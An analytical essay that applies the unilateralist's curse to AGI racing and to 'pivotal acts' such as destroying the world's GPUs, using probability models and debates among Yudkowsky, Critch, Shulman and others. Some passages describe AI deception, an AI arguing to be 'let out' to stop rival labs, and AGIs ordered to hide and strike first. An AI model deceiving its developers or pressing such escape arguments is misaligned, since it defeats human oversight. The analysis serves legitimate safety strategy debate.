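# Whether the unilateralist's curse tells against pivotal acts or against reckless AGI builders

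## The unilateralist's curse and the idea of a pivotal act

The unilateralist's curse is the excess of harmful initiatives that results when any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead on its own judgement. Each actor estimates how much good a step would do, and the estimates differ because everyone makes errors. The step happens as soon as one actor finds it worthwhile, so the decision rests on the most favourable estimate, which is usually too favourable. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, three researchers at the University of Oxford, named the effect in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), later published as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

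People have since invoked the idea in an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, which several companies and states are trying to build. Some people who expect AGI to be lethally dangerous think that the first project able to control one should use it to stop all the others, a step they call a pivotal act. A builder who launches an AGI and whoever performs a pivotal act both risk everyone's future on their own judgement, so each can accuse the other of being the actor that the curse describes.

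### The winner's curse

Economists knew the same effect from auctions. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, asked why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned their buyers so little. Thaler (1988) sets out their answer in *The Winner's Curse*. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every bidder, and the estimates made by each firm's geologists are correct on average. The estimates will still vary widely, because nobody can see how much oil is underground. Firms with high estimates tend to bid high, so the winner is likely to be a firm whose geologists overestimated the tract's value. The auctions a firm wins are not a random sample of those it enters, as an excerpt from the new edition of Thaler's book explains in Fortune (2025).

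Thaler counts it as the winner's curse whether the winner loses money or only earns less than it expected. In an experiment he describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students in Boston bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students guessed too low on average, at $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than a jar was worth.

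The winner's curse gets worse with more bidders. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, groups of three to five bidders typically made a profit, about 65 percent of what theory predicts for rational players. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, when theory predicted a gain of $4.68. The subjects bid more aggressively as the number of rivals grew, although rational bidders would have become more cautious.

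The evidence from real oil leases is less clear. One team examined 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969 and found that firms lost an average of $192,128 per lease, in present value, and that 62 percent of the leases had no oil or gas. A second team, using different assumptions about prices and interest, found that firms had made money on the same sales. But it also calculated that twelve of the eighteen most active bidders would have earned more by scaling down all their bids.

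A careful bidder can avoid the winner's curse by asking what the tract is worth given that everyone else valued it lower than she did. She then bids below her own estimate, which auction theorists call shading. Robert Wilson worked out the best strategy for such auctions in the 1960s and 1970s. According to *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize that Wilson shared, his analysis shows that bidders should be more cautious the more uncertain the value is.

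Bostrom and colleagues extended this structure from purchases to decisions about the common good. In one of their examples, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the Earth's average temperature falls by almost one degree. The majority's judgement makes no difference, because any nation can act alone and none can undo another's decision to act. In one of their real cases, many people in the mid-nineteenth century were in a position to introduce wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

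A bidder who overpays at an auction bears the loss, but Austin's rabbits ate everybody's crops, including those of people who had rightly chosen not to release any.

### The model

In the argument's mathematical form, N actors are all considering the same initiative. Its true value, V*, is how much better or worse the world would be with the initiative than without it. Nobody knows V*, so each actor relies on an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if that estimate is above zero.

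Suppose that V* is negative, so that the right decision is to leave the initiative alone. An actor will get this wrong only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error greater than −V*. Write F for the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so that F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. A single actor then holds back with probability F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that somebody goes ahead is whatever remains:

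1 − F(−V*)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and V* is −1, the initiative is bad by about the size of a typical error. F(1) is then 0.841, so one actor alone goes ahead mistakenly 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50 percent with four actors, 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten, even though each actor's own chance stays at 16 percent. (Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50 percent at four; the exact figure is 49.9.) The same calculation for milder and worse initiatives gives the following chances that somebody acts.

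| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | over 99% | 97% | 37% |

As N grows, the chance that at least one actor will try a harmful initiative approaches certainty, however bad the initiative is. Bostrom and colleagues prove this in a note to the working paper. The one exception is when errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds it, because then no actor will misjudge the initiative badly enough to try it.

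The expected harm is the chance that someone acts multiplied by the size of the damage. For five actors, it is 0.42 when V* is −0.5, 0.58 when V* is −1 and 0.22 when V* is −2. When errors are normally distributed, the curse therefore does the most expected harm where an initiative is moderately bad relative to people's uncertainty about it. Slightly bad initiatives nearly always go ahead but do little damage, and obviously terrible ones seldom go ahead. The size of the errors therefore matters as much as the number of actors. Even an initiative with catastrophic consequences can fall in the dangerous middle range if people's estimates of it are inaccurate enough.

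If the initiative is good, however, having more actors helps. When V* is +1, a lone actor goes ahead 84 percent of the time, while the chance that at least one of five actors does so exceeds 99.9 percent. A large N therefore makes both good and harmful initiatives more likely to go ahead, and the actors do not know which kind they face.

All the actors in the model want the common good and disagree only about what would serve it. Each is as likely to overestimate an initiative's value as to underestimate it. The bias appears only at the level of the group, because one favourable verdict is enough for the initiative to go ahead. If the same five actors had averaged their estimates and acted on the result, an initiative with V* of −1 would have gone ahead about 1 percent of the time instead of 58. Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century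 result that the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if its members are each right more often than not and err independently. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, while the highest overshoots it by more, on average by 1.16 standard deviations among five actors and 1.54 among ten.

Ordinary optimism can add to the curse, but it is a separate problem. An actor who habitually overrates its own projects may do damage even when no one else is involved. Habitual pessimism works against the curse, and the working paper allows that the two errors might usefully balance in some such cases, though it suggests that these may be rare. The model also does not require an irreversible step. Where people can undo a mistake, the harm is milder, either wasted effort or a struggle between those who want the thing done and those who want it undone.

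Bostrom and colleagues conclude that an actor in such a situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the curse. They call this the principle of conformity and extend it to spoilers, who can each block an initiative single-handedly. With spoilers, the curse is reversed and too little gets done.

The result depends on some assumptions, and AGI puts each of them under strain.

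- The actors share a goal. If they pursue their own interests instead, harm can come from a conflict between private and common good, and better estimates would not cure it.
- Their errors are independent. If ten actors all rely on the same mistaken argument and err in step, they are no more dangerous than one, and the figure of 82 percent falls back to 16.
- They are equally able to act, and equally good judges. If only two of the ten have the means, N is two and the chance is 29 percent.
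- The initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. That is nearly true of releasing rabbits. It is much less obvious for a technology that one laboratory might handle carefully and another carelessly.

### Pivotal acts

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. The entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, uses the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The entry calls this definition guarded, meaning that the bar is deliberately high because people will want to stretch the term. For instance, a researcher with a paper on legal liability for factory robots might argue that it bears on human survival through economic growth and relations between states, but a chain that long could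 connect almost anything to survival.

Arbital illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act with a deck of cards. Most of the cards are harmless, but a few are aces, which stand for superintelligent AIs. Black aces are disastrous and red aces are good. Somebody keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that changes the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal. One that slows the dealing by 1 percent is too minor to count, as is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, though that would be welcome. Curing cancer is not pivotal either, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. A world government with a strong system for monitoring dangerous technology counts as a borderline case.

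On this definition, a pivotal act need not stop anybody. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that makes working computer copies of fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them ample time to work out how to make AI safe. Researchers at first used "pivotal" both for events that would save the world and for events that would destroy it, but by late 2021 they used it only for the former. According to the post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term came up in discussion from 2020 and became much more common after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people learned it from context rather than from the definition.

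MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, uses "pivotal act" in the narrower sense that matters for the curse. It means a large task, done with an AGI, that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI, one whose goals its makers have failed to make safe. Yudkowsky argues that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects five more projects to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Nor would it help, he argues, for the leading project to build only something weak and harmless, since another project would build something stronger. He concludes that one of the actors with AGI has to use it to change the situation permanently while there are still few of them.

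He adds that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. If a safe system or unaided people could do it, somebody could do it already. Whoever performs a pivotal act must therefore run a machine capable of killing everybody, and must get its design right on the first critical attempt.

Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", or sometimes "melt all GPUs", which means destroying the graphics processors that companies use to train and run AI worldwide. He offered it to show scale. In *AGI Ruin* he explicitly denies advocating it and gives a technical reason, that microscopic machines that search for chips across the open world would be needlessly hard to make safe. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would take. He chose an example he could disown because he thinks every known pivotal act lies outside what people will discuss as acceptable policy. The real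 proposal, whatever it is, would still need to be on something like that scale, and would still override the wishes of the chips' owners or of other builders. MIRI later revised the text to say "pivotal use" instead of "pivotal act", but didn't change the argument.

Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that could carry out the task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. That is reasonable only if the alternative is worse, and he believes the alternative is the death of practically everyone. Somebody who puts the default risk, the probability of catastrophe if nobody performs a pivotal act, at a few percent would consider using the same AGI a terrible gamble. Much of the disagreement over V* is about the default risk.

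Others agree that the world needs to change course but reject the idea that a single actor should change it. The post *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes reaching safety through many acts by many people and institutions, which it calls a pivotal process. Coordinating so many actors takes more effort, but this approach may be more practical and require less extreme risks.

### The same model applied twice

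The formula applies to any initiative, including the launch of an AGI. Suppose five builders can each launch one, and the true value of a launch is −1 in the units used above. If the builders judge independently and each launches unless its own estimate is negative, the chance that at least one launches is 58 percent. The builder most inclined to underrate the danger will be the one that launches. On this reading, the remedy is to take the decision away from the most optimistic builder, which a successful pivotal act would do in a single step.

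The initiative could also be the pivotal act itself. The candidates are mostly the same five projects, because Yudkowsky thinks only a project with a powerful AGI could perform one. If V* is again −1, the chance that at least one of them tries is again 58 percent, and any that tries will probably have overestimated its control over its own AI or the danger from its rivals. The remedy in this case is for no project to act alone.

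The two cases are also connected. A pivotal act is more valuable when the default risk is higher, and the first case is a reason to think that risk is high. But a project that takes an especially dark view of its rivals will therefore form an especially favourable estimate of the value of stopping them, and the second case gives it grounds to distrust unusually favourable estimates. Does the curse, then, tell against the builders, the actor who would stop them, both, or neither?

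## The case that the curse already operates among AGI builders

One answer is that the curse already applies to the AGI industry. Several builders could each launch an AGI. They disagree about the danger, and whoever worries least will take the risk on everyone's behalf. Careful builders cannot remove that risk by holding back, so something has to stop all of them.

No one seems to defend this whole argument. Writers who apply the curse to AGI builders mostly want states to cooperate, and those who call for a pivotal act do not appear to mention the curse by name. The link between the curse and the call for a pivotal act is therefore a reconstruction, though most of the separate claims have a defender.

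### The least cautious builder

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the curse to AGI most directly. They write about the rivalry between the United States and China, and their greatest fear is that a race ends with no human in control. They point out that even builders who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Development may then fall under the curse, "with the least cautious actor determining the outcome". A single builder that fails to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

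People in the field disagree about how dangerous AGI is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed worries about safety. Heads of companies disagree too. *What if we just didn't build AGI*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation was between 10 and 25 percent. In 2022 Yudkowsky complained in his list for MIRI that the leaders of some large laboratories openly scorned all talk of AGI safety, and he named Facebook AI Research. Leaders like that have little reason to hold back, even if others in the field see a serious risk.

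Carl Shulman, who co-wrote an early model of an AI race, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In 2025 he was arguing on the same forum with Matthew Barnett, who sees ordinary disagreement among builders rather than a trap. Shulman attributes risky behaviour mainly to competition. Builders who think AI might wipe out humanity reason that they would die even if a rival built the AI responsible, but that they can only gain control over a powerful AGI by being fast. So each builder ignores the total risk and counts only what it adds to the risk its rivals already impose.

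Suppose, for illustration, that a builder expects its rivals to bring a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Cutting corners would raise the total to 21 percent but greatly improve the builder's own chance of winning, so it decides to accept the extra risk. Its rivals now face 21 percent and reason the same way. Shulman thinks builders can reach very high levels of risk this way, even by their own estimates. He adds that differences of opinion make this worse because "the most unconcerned players set a higher baseline risk spontaneously".

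Only that last remark describes the unilateralist's curse. Builders who all see the danger but race anyway have conflicting interests, and may not have misjudged anything. But the two problems make each other worse. If one builder honestly sees little danger and presses ahead, the worried ones have a competitive reason to follow. One builder's mistake can then be enough to cause the harm, even if the other four have judged the danger correctly.

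### Why restraint by careful builders does not help

In the model, the chance of a launch would fall from 58 percent to 50 if one of the five builders, picked at random, left the field, and to 40 if two left. But builders do not leave at random, since those readiest to promise not to launch had already decided against it. If the four most cautious builders all renounced AGI, the chance would still be 58 percent.

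Outside the model, restraint by careful actors can make things worse. Shulman argues that if the United States slowed down without a binding agreement, its lead over China would shrink, and the leading projects would have less time for alignment work when they most needed it. He compares such a pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once while Russia and China kept theirs.

Careless builders may also be faster. In a 2022 reply to Andrew Critch, who had proposed pivotal processes as an alternative to pivotal acts, Rob Bensinger of MIRI predicted that safety-conscious projects would be at "a major speed disadvantage". He also expected that once some group knew how to build AGI, an AGI would destroy the world within a few years unless a pivotal act or process came first. He was therefore reluctant to impose any extra procedure on careful projects that alignment didn't strictly require,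 since they might then finish too late or cut corners to make up time. Rendall and colleagues also write that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier, so those willing to ignore safety may reach superintelligence first.

In the basic model, a launch has the same value whoever undertakes it. If Bensinger is right, however, the builder most likely to launch is also the one most likely to launch badly, and the launch that happens will be worse than the average one would have been.

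The record so far gives Bensinger's prediction limited support. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. By the company's own account, its AI model Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of its code. Evidently a company can voice concern about safety and still remain among the leading developers. But Bensinger was describing a later stage, when one project already has an AGI and must choose between months of safety work and launching before a rival does. No one has yet seen builders face that choice with a machine that could kill everyone.

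Yudkowsky argues that even if all the powerful builders refrained together, this would only delay the deadline, because ever weaker actors would become able to build AGI with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power. Rendall and colleagues concede much the same about international restrictions. They think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

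### Repeated chances to launch

The 58 percent figure covers one decision by each builder. A builder that decides against launching this year can reconsider next year, with a stronger model and perhaps less money.

Suppose the five builders decide again every year, a launch is still worth −1, and each builder's error is independent of their earlier errors. The chance that nobody launches is 0.42 in a given year and 0.42³, or about 7 percent, over three years, so the chance that somebody launches within three years is about 93 percent.

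This assumes that a builder's misjudgement in one year is independent of its misjudgement in the next, which is hard to believe. A laboratory head who thinks the danger is science fiction will probably still think so a year later. If errors persist completely, five builders who all hold back in the first year will hold back in every later year, and the chance of a launch stays at 58 percent unless new builders enter.

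The table gives the chance that at least one builder has launched by the end of each period. In the second row, half the variance of each builder's error is permanent and half is new every year.

| | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New errors every year | 58% | 82% | 93% | 99% |
| Errors half permanent | 58% | 77% | 86% | 93% |
| Permanent errors, same five builders | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
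| Permanent errors, one new builder a year | 58% | 65% | 70% | 79% |

The truth is presumably somewhere between the first row and the third. Builders learn from each new model, but they interpret what they learn through opinions they have held for years. Some of the evidence also reaches all of them at once, which makes their errors less independent and lowers every figure. But if Yudkowsky is right that weaker and weaker actors will be able to build AGI, the figures would be higher, because there would eventually be many more than one new builder a year.

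The calculation also fixes the value of a launch at −1, which favours the case for stopping everyone. If alignment research makes a launch a little safer each year, a launch in year five is a smaller mistake than one in year one, and might not be a mistake at all. Delay alone would then be worth a good deal.

Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, had reached a similar result without the curse. If every AI project carries some existential risk (a risk of extinction or comparable permanent ruin), humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. Ten projects that each carried an independent 5 percent risk would together carry about 40 percent, even if every builder judged the danger perfectly and considered 5 percent acceptable. With the curse, some projects will also go ahead that their builders would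 have refused if better informed. Dewey considers several ways to end the period of risk, including a decisive technological advantage for one actor, which is close to what people later called a pivotal act.

The danger might continue even after a successful launch. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a year before their paper with Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that the catastrophic risks of AI are not one-shot. Someone could misuse an AGI to kill millions of people long after the first AGI had arrived safely.

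### From stopping every builder to a pivotal act

A remedy has to restrain even the least cautious builder. A successful pivotal act would do so without anybody's agreement, which is why it appeals to people who find the case so far convincing.

The value of such an act depends on how far the curse already operates among builders. An act that works perfectly and does no damage of its own prevents an expected loss equal to the chance of a launch multiplied by the harm a launch would do. Over three years, that is 93 percent of the harm if builders' errors are new each year, and 58 percent if they are permanent and no new builders enter. If all the builders would have held back anyway, the act prevents nothing, and no benefit offsets any damage it does.

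The calculation also assumes that launching an AGI is a mistake. The curse makes a harmful launch more likely to happen, but it isn't evidence that a launch would be harmful. Someone who thinks that V* is positive should welcome having five independent builders. Proponents have to rely on the arguments about alignment in *AGI Ruin* and elsewhere to show that a launch would be dangerous.

The case also assumes that nobody could defend against a bad AGI once it existed. For defence to fail, Eli Tyre argues in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, there must be a weapon that either favours attack over defence or lets a small advantage in intelligence outweigh a large disadvantage in resources. It must also be possible to develop that weapon cheaply or in secret. Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and difficult engineering, so the world has managed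 to limit them to about nine powers. If anyone could make a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, Tyre writes, there would be little hope of preventing it.

Tyre thinks a war involving AGI would probably meet these conditions, because an attacker can choose among all possible weapons and needs only one that works, whereas a defender has to be ready for all of them. A reader objected that the same reasoning would have predicted an easy Russian victory in Ukraine. Tyre admits to being unsure what to make of this, but suggests that wars of total annihilation, in which such weapons would count most, have been rare. The premise therefore remains open, and if many well-behaved AIs could defend the world against a slightly stronger hostile one, the least cautious builder could not decide everyone's fate by launching.

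Solving alignment might not be enough to prevent catastrophe either. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* imagines AGIs that faithfully obey their owners. Unless somebody performs a pivotal act, more and more people come to own one, until an owner orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and strike first. The post raises the concern that the worst person will tend to move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. This resembles the argument about the least cautious builder, except that the first mover acts out of ruthlessness rather than misjudgement.

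Neither Shulman nor Rendall and colleagues conclude in favour of a pivotal act. Shulman wants an international agreement under which each state would regulate its own companies. He notes that the American and Chinese governments could already forbid their companies to race negligently if they believed in the danger and prioritised it. He expects them to find it much harder to agree with each other than to control their own firms.

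Rendall and colleagues want cooperation and shared research on safety. They criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal that the United States should race ahead and use its lead to set up a global safety regime. In their view, he assumed that China would not start a preventive war in the meantime, and that Washington could afterwards either intimidate the Chinese government or disarm and overthrow it with bearable losses. Anyone planning a pivotal act against a nuclear power would have to answer the same objection.

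They also describe a "flipside" of the curse. If one state learns how to align an AI and shares the method, other states will probably adopt it, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A single careful actor could change the outcome for everyone by sharing a method, without stopping anybody.

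This is a serious alternative, but it works best on builders who already want a solution. A builder that sees no danger will adopt a free safety method if it doesn't reduce speed or performance. If it does, the builder that most needs the method will be the least willing to adopt it.

### Builders that would rather wait

Shulman thinks that most heads of AI companies who really expect to create AGI would want a year or two for safety testing and engineering as they approached it, if they had no competitors to fear. He expects that the American and Chinese governments would want the same if they saw evidence of AI misbehaving and were not rivals.

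If he is right, most builders care about the danger, but this is only weak evidence against the curse. In the model, each builder holds back 84 percent of the time when a launch is worth −1, so we should expect most builders to be cautious even if the curse operates. Restraint by the least worried builder, after the others had held back, would be stronger evidence.

Better testing might make such restraint more likely. If builders heed the results, their errors should shrink, and a given bad launch becomes less likely to look good to any of them. Halving the size of the errors would turn an initiative worth −1 in the model's units into one worth −2, and the chance that at least one of five builders launches would drop from 58 to 11 percent.

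There may also be fewer reckless builders than the argument supposes. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of such a race. But they warn that China might start racing if Americans keep acting as if it already is.

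Some builders say openly that they would like someone to slow everybody down. Anthropic called for a coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026, and in November both Anthropic and OpenAI published ideas for pacing the field. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an employee who believes that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. These statements fit the case rather well, because a builder that thought its own restraint was enough could just stop, without asking for a mechanism that bound its rivals too.

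### What proponents now ask for

In 2022 Bensinger thought that most of humanity's hope lay in someone performing a pivotal act, but he was not committed to a lone actor. He wrote that people should obviously choose a process instead if it turned out more likely to succeed. He disagreed with Critch mainly about whether to make it disreputable to discuss pivotal acts. Tyre also left open whether one group, a state or a coalition of states would carry out the act.

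The best-known proponents have since focused their public effort on a halt by agreement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international halt to developing superintelligence. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, recommends that nobody build superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. Others who fear the same outcome ask for less. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

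An international halt would address the problem of the least cautious builder because it would cover every builder, including those who see no danger. Yudkowsky allowed for this in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that restraint by the powerful only postpones the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. Many governments would now have to agree to stop that progress together, and a government that thought the danger imaginary could refuse to join.

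Shulman points out that even Yudkowsky does not want a permanent ban on AI. Somebody would therefore eventually have to judge that a launch had become safe, and *The Problem* would leave that judgement to scientists collectively rather than to the most optimistic builder.

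## The case that the curse condemns whoever would perform a pivotal act

The project that performs a pivotal act would decide for itself whether to do so. It is also an AGI builder, so it must believe that its AI is safe to command as well as that imposing the act on the world does more good than harm. If several projects are working towards being able to perform such an act, the first to believe both things has probably overestimated both the safety of its AI and the value of the act.

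### Two favourable estimates

Suppose five projects' AIs are becoming safer at the same pace. Each project estimates its own progress without bias, and its error has a standard deviation of one year of safety work. Since the largest of five independent errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, the first project to think its AI is ready will on average be about fourteen months short of ready. With ten projects, the largest error averages 1.54 standard deviations, and the shortfall is about eighteen months.

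A project also has to judge whether the act is worthwhile, and needing two favourable estimates gives some protection. Suppose the AI's safety and the act's benefits each fall one standard deviation short of what would justify going ahead. If a project's errors about the two are unrelated, it will wrongly approve both only 2.5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of five projects does so is 12 percent, compared with 58 percent when each had only one estimate to get wrong.

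The protection is much weaker if the AI is the only problem and the act's benefits exceed what is needed by one standard deviation. It vanishes if the errors match, so that a project too hopeful about its AI is equally too hopeful about what the act would achieve. The table gives the chance that at least one project goes ahead.

| What falls short | Projects | Unrelated errors | Fully linked errors |
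|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 5 | 51% | 58% |
| Safety only | 10 | 76% | 82% |
| Safety and benefits | 5 | 12% | 58% |
| Safety and benefits | 10 | 23% | 82% |

When a pivotal act's true safety and benefit both fall short of the thresholds for acting, and the errors in estimating them are unrelated, the act is unlikely to happen. Anyone who does perform it will have badly overestimated both, by about 1.5 standard deviations each on average, because smaller errors would not have put both estimates over their thresholds.

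The errors could easily be large. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate, and point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Anyone who would perform a pivotal act has to assess their rivals' AI as well as their own, and has less information about their rivals'.

The two beliefs are also in tension. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard will expect rivals to fail at it and so see value in stopping them, but should expect to fail too. To justify the act, a performer has to believe that it can manage alignment and that its rivals can't.

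Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models how such a gap affects a builder's incentives. Two rivals can each deploy an AGI, and each loses D in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If they are equally safe, each faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so a larger D does not deter either from deploying first.

Now let a builder believe that its own AI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. Going first then has an extra attraction, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

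D(π_self − π_rival)

A builder that puts the two probabilities at 80 and 60 percent will count a fifth of the harm from a catastrophe as a reason to deploy first, so it will deploy more readily the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be.

Tan identifies this effect with the unilateralist's curse. That is a little loose, because the curse concerns estimates that selection has inflated, and a builder that really was 20 points safer would be right to count the premium. But a builder's estimate of its safety lead is the kind that selection inflates. If five equally safe builders each judge their own AI and their rivals' with independent errors of about 10 percentage points, the most confident will on average believe itself about 16 points safer than the others.

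Tan says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have each justified moving fast by their belief that they are more competent at safety than their rivals, which can be true of at most one of them.

### Critch's objections

In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote a post against what he called pivotal act intentions. He did not invoke the curse, but several of his objections bear on it. He had heard the same argument from dozens of people, and at least a dozen of them were not joking. It has three steps:

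1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware, for instance with tiny robots that seek out processors.

Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would say "the world", not "the group", lets the other projects continue. He denies that the third follows, because a group with an AGI does not have to do everything itself. Before it has an AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not thought them possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. He took this idea further in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*.

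As Critch reports it, the third step applies to a group whose AGI is aligned well enough "that they believe they can safely issue instructions to it". This wording matters for the curse because a group that is wrong about its AGI meets the condition as easily as one that is right. Demonstrations to outsiders would help, because people who had not built the AI could check the builders' opinion of it.

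Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, for emergencies like an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation building one unsafely. But he opposes AGI teams planning to build such weapons themselves.

This would take the decision away from people who are in a position to act only because they think well of their own AI. It would help little if each state kept its own device and fired it on its own judgement, since there would be many actors again.

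Some of Critch's other objections would hold even if the performer's judgement were perfect, because the harm comes from how others react. He expects that people who leave a team with such plans will tell others about them. Other companies will learn that the team is willing to violate their property, and their staff will fear for their physical safety. Frightened rivals take more risks, and they also race harder because only one project can end up in control. One commenter doubted that the plans would intensify the race much, because the incentives to race were already so strong.

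He also warns that an AGI asked to carry out or even plan an attack on this scale might be deceptive. A commenter added that "let me out so that I can stop all the bad AI companies" is the sort of argument to expect from an AI trying to escape its makers' control.

Deception by an AI makes its developers' estimate of its safety less reliable. The model of the curse assumes that each project's errors are independent, but if every project trains and tests its AI by similar methods, the same kind of deception could fool them all. Consulting the other projects would then give false reassurance.

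### Whether the teams need to be biased

The blogger Scott Alexander took a middle position in the discussion under the post. He agreed that founding a company to perform a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea, but thought that somebody who turns out to be able to perform one perhaps should. He argued that the ability to destroy every competing project is evidence that other projects are close behind, and that regulation is too weak, since it did not stop the project that gained this ability. He suggested a norm that good people who stumble into that position should take the opportunity.

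He worried more about a team that rushed into an act without being sure its own AI was aligned. But he thought this called for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, weighing the risk of acting now with an unaligned AI against the risk that someone else would build one while the team waited. He asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be "systematically biased" in that calculation.

The curse is a reason for concern even if no team is biased. If five teams make Alexander's calculation, each as likely to err towards waiting as towards acting, an auditor would find nothing wrong with their methods. But if the act's true value is −1, any team that acts must have overestimated it by more than a standard deviation, or it would have waited.

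A team's cost-benefit analysis can therefore be sound and still be a poor guide to whether the act should happen, because it omits the fact that other teams in the same position considered the act and held back.

Alexander's norm would also increase the number of actors, because it applies to anyone who considers themselves good. He argued that it need not speed up the race, since good people should be equally happy for any other good person to perform the act. But a builder that credits itself with a saviour premium would care who performs it. Critch expected teams to compete partly to apply their own pet theories of alignment.

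There are also reasons to expect bias. Critch predicts that a team that has finally obtained a powerful technology will feel pressure to make a difference with it, and to act before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves. That pressure would distort the judgement of even a team with no known rivals.

Recruitment could make matters worse. Critch points out that a pivotal act project needs staff who will tolerate a highly adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. He mentions this mainly because it would make the team hard to manage and hard for others to trust, but people who doubted the plan would also tend not to join, or to leave. A project with a thousand employees might then have little more independent judgement than one with ten, and agreement among its staff would be weak evidence that the plan was sound.

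### An overconfident performer may still be right

A project should trust its favourable estimate less after allowing for selection, but the act may still be worth performing. Suppose a project thinks its AI is 80 percent likely to obey, when the real figure is 50 percent. If obedience would save everyone and the risk of catastrophe without the act is 90 percent, the project is right to act even though it is badly overconfident. It would be wrong to act if that risk were low enough.

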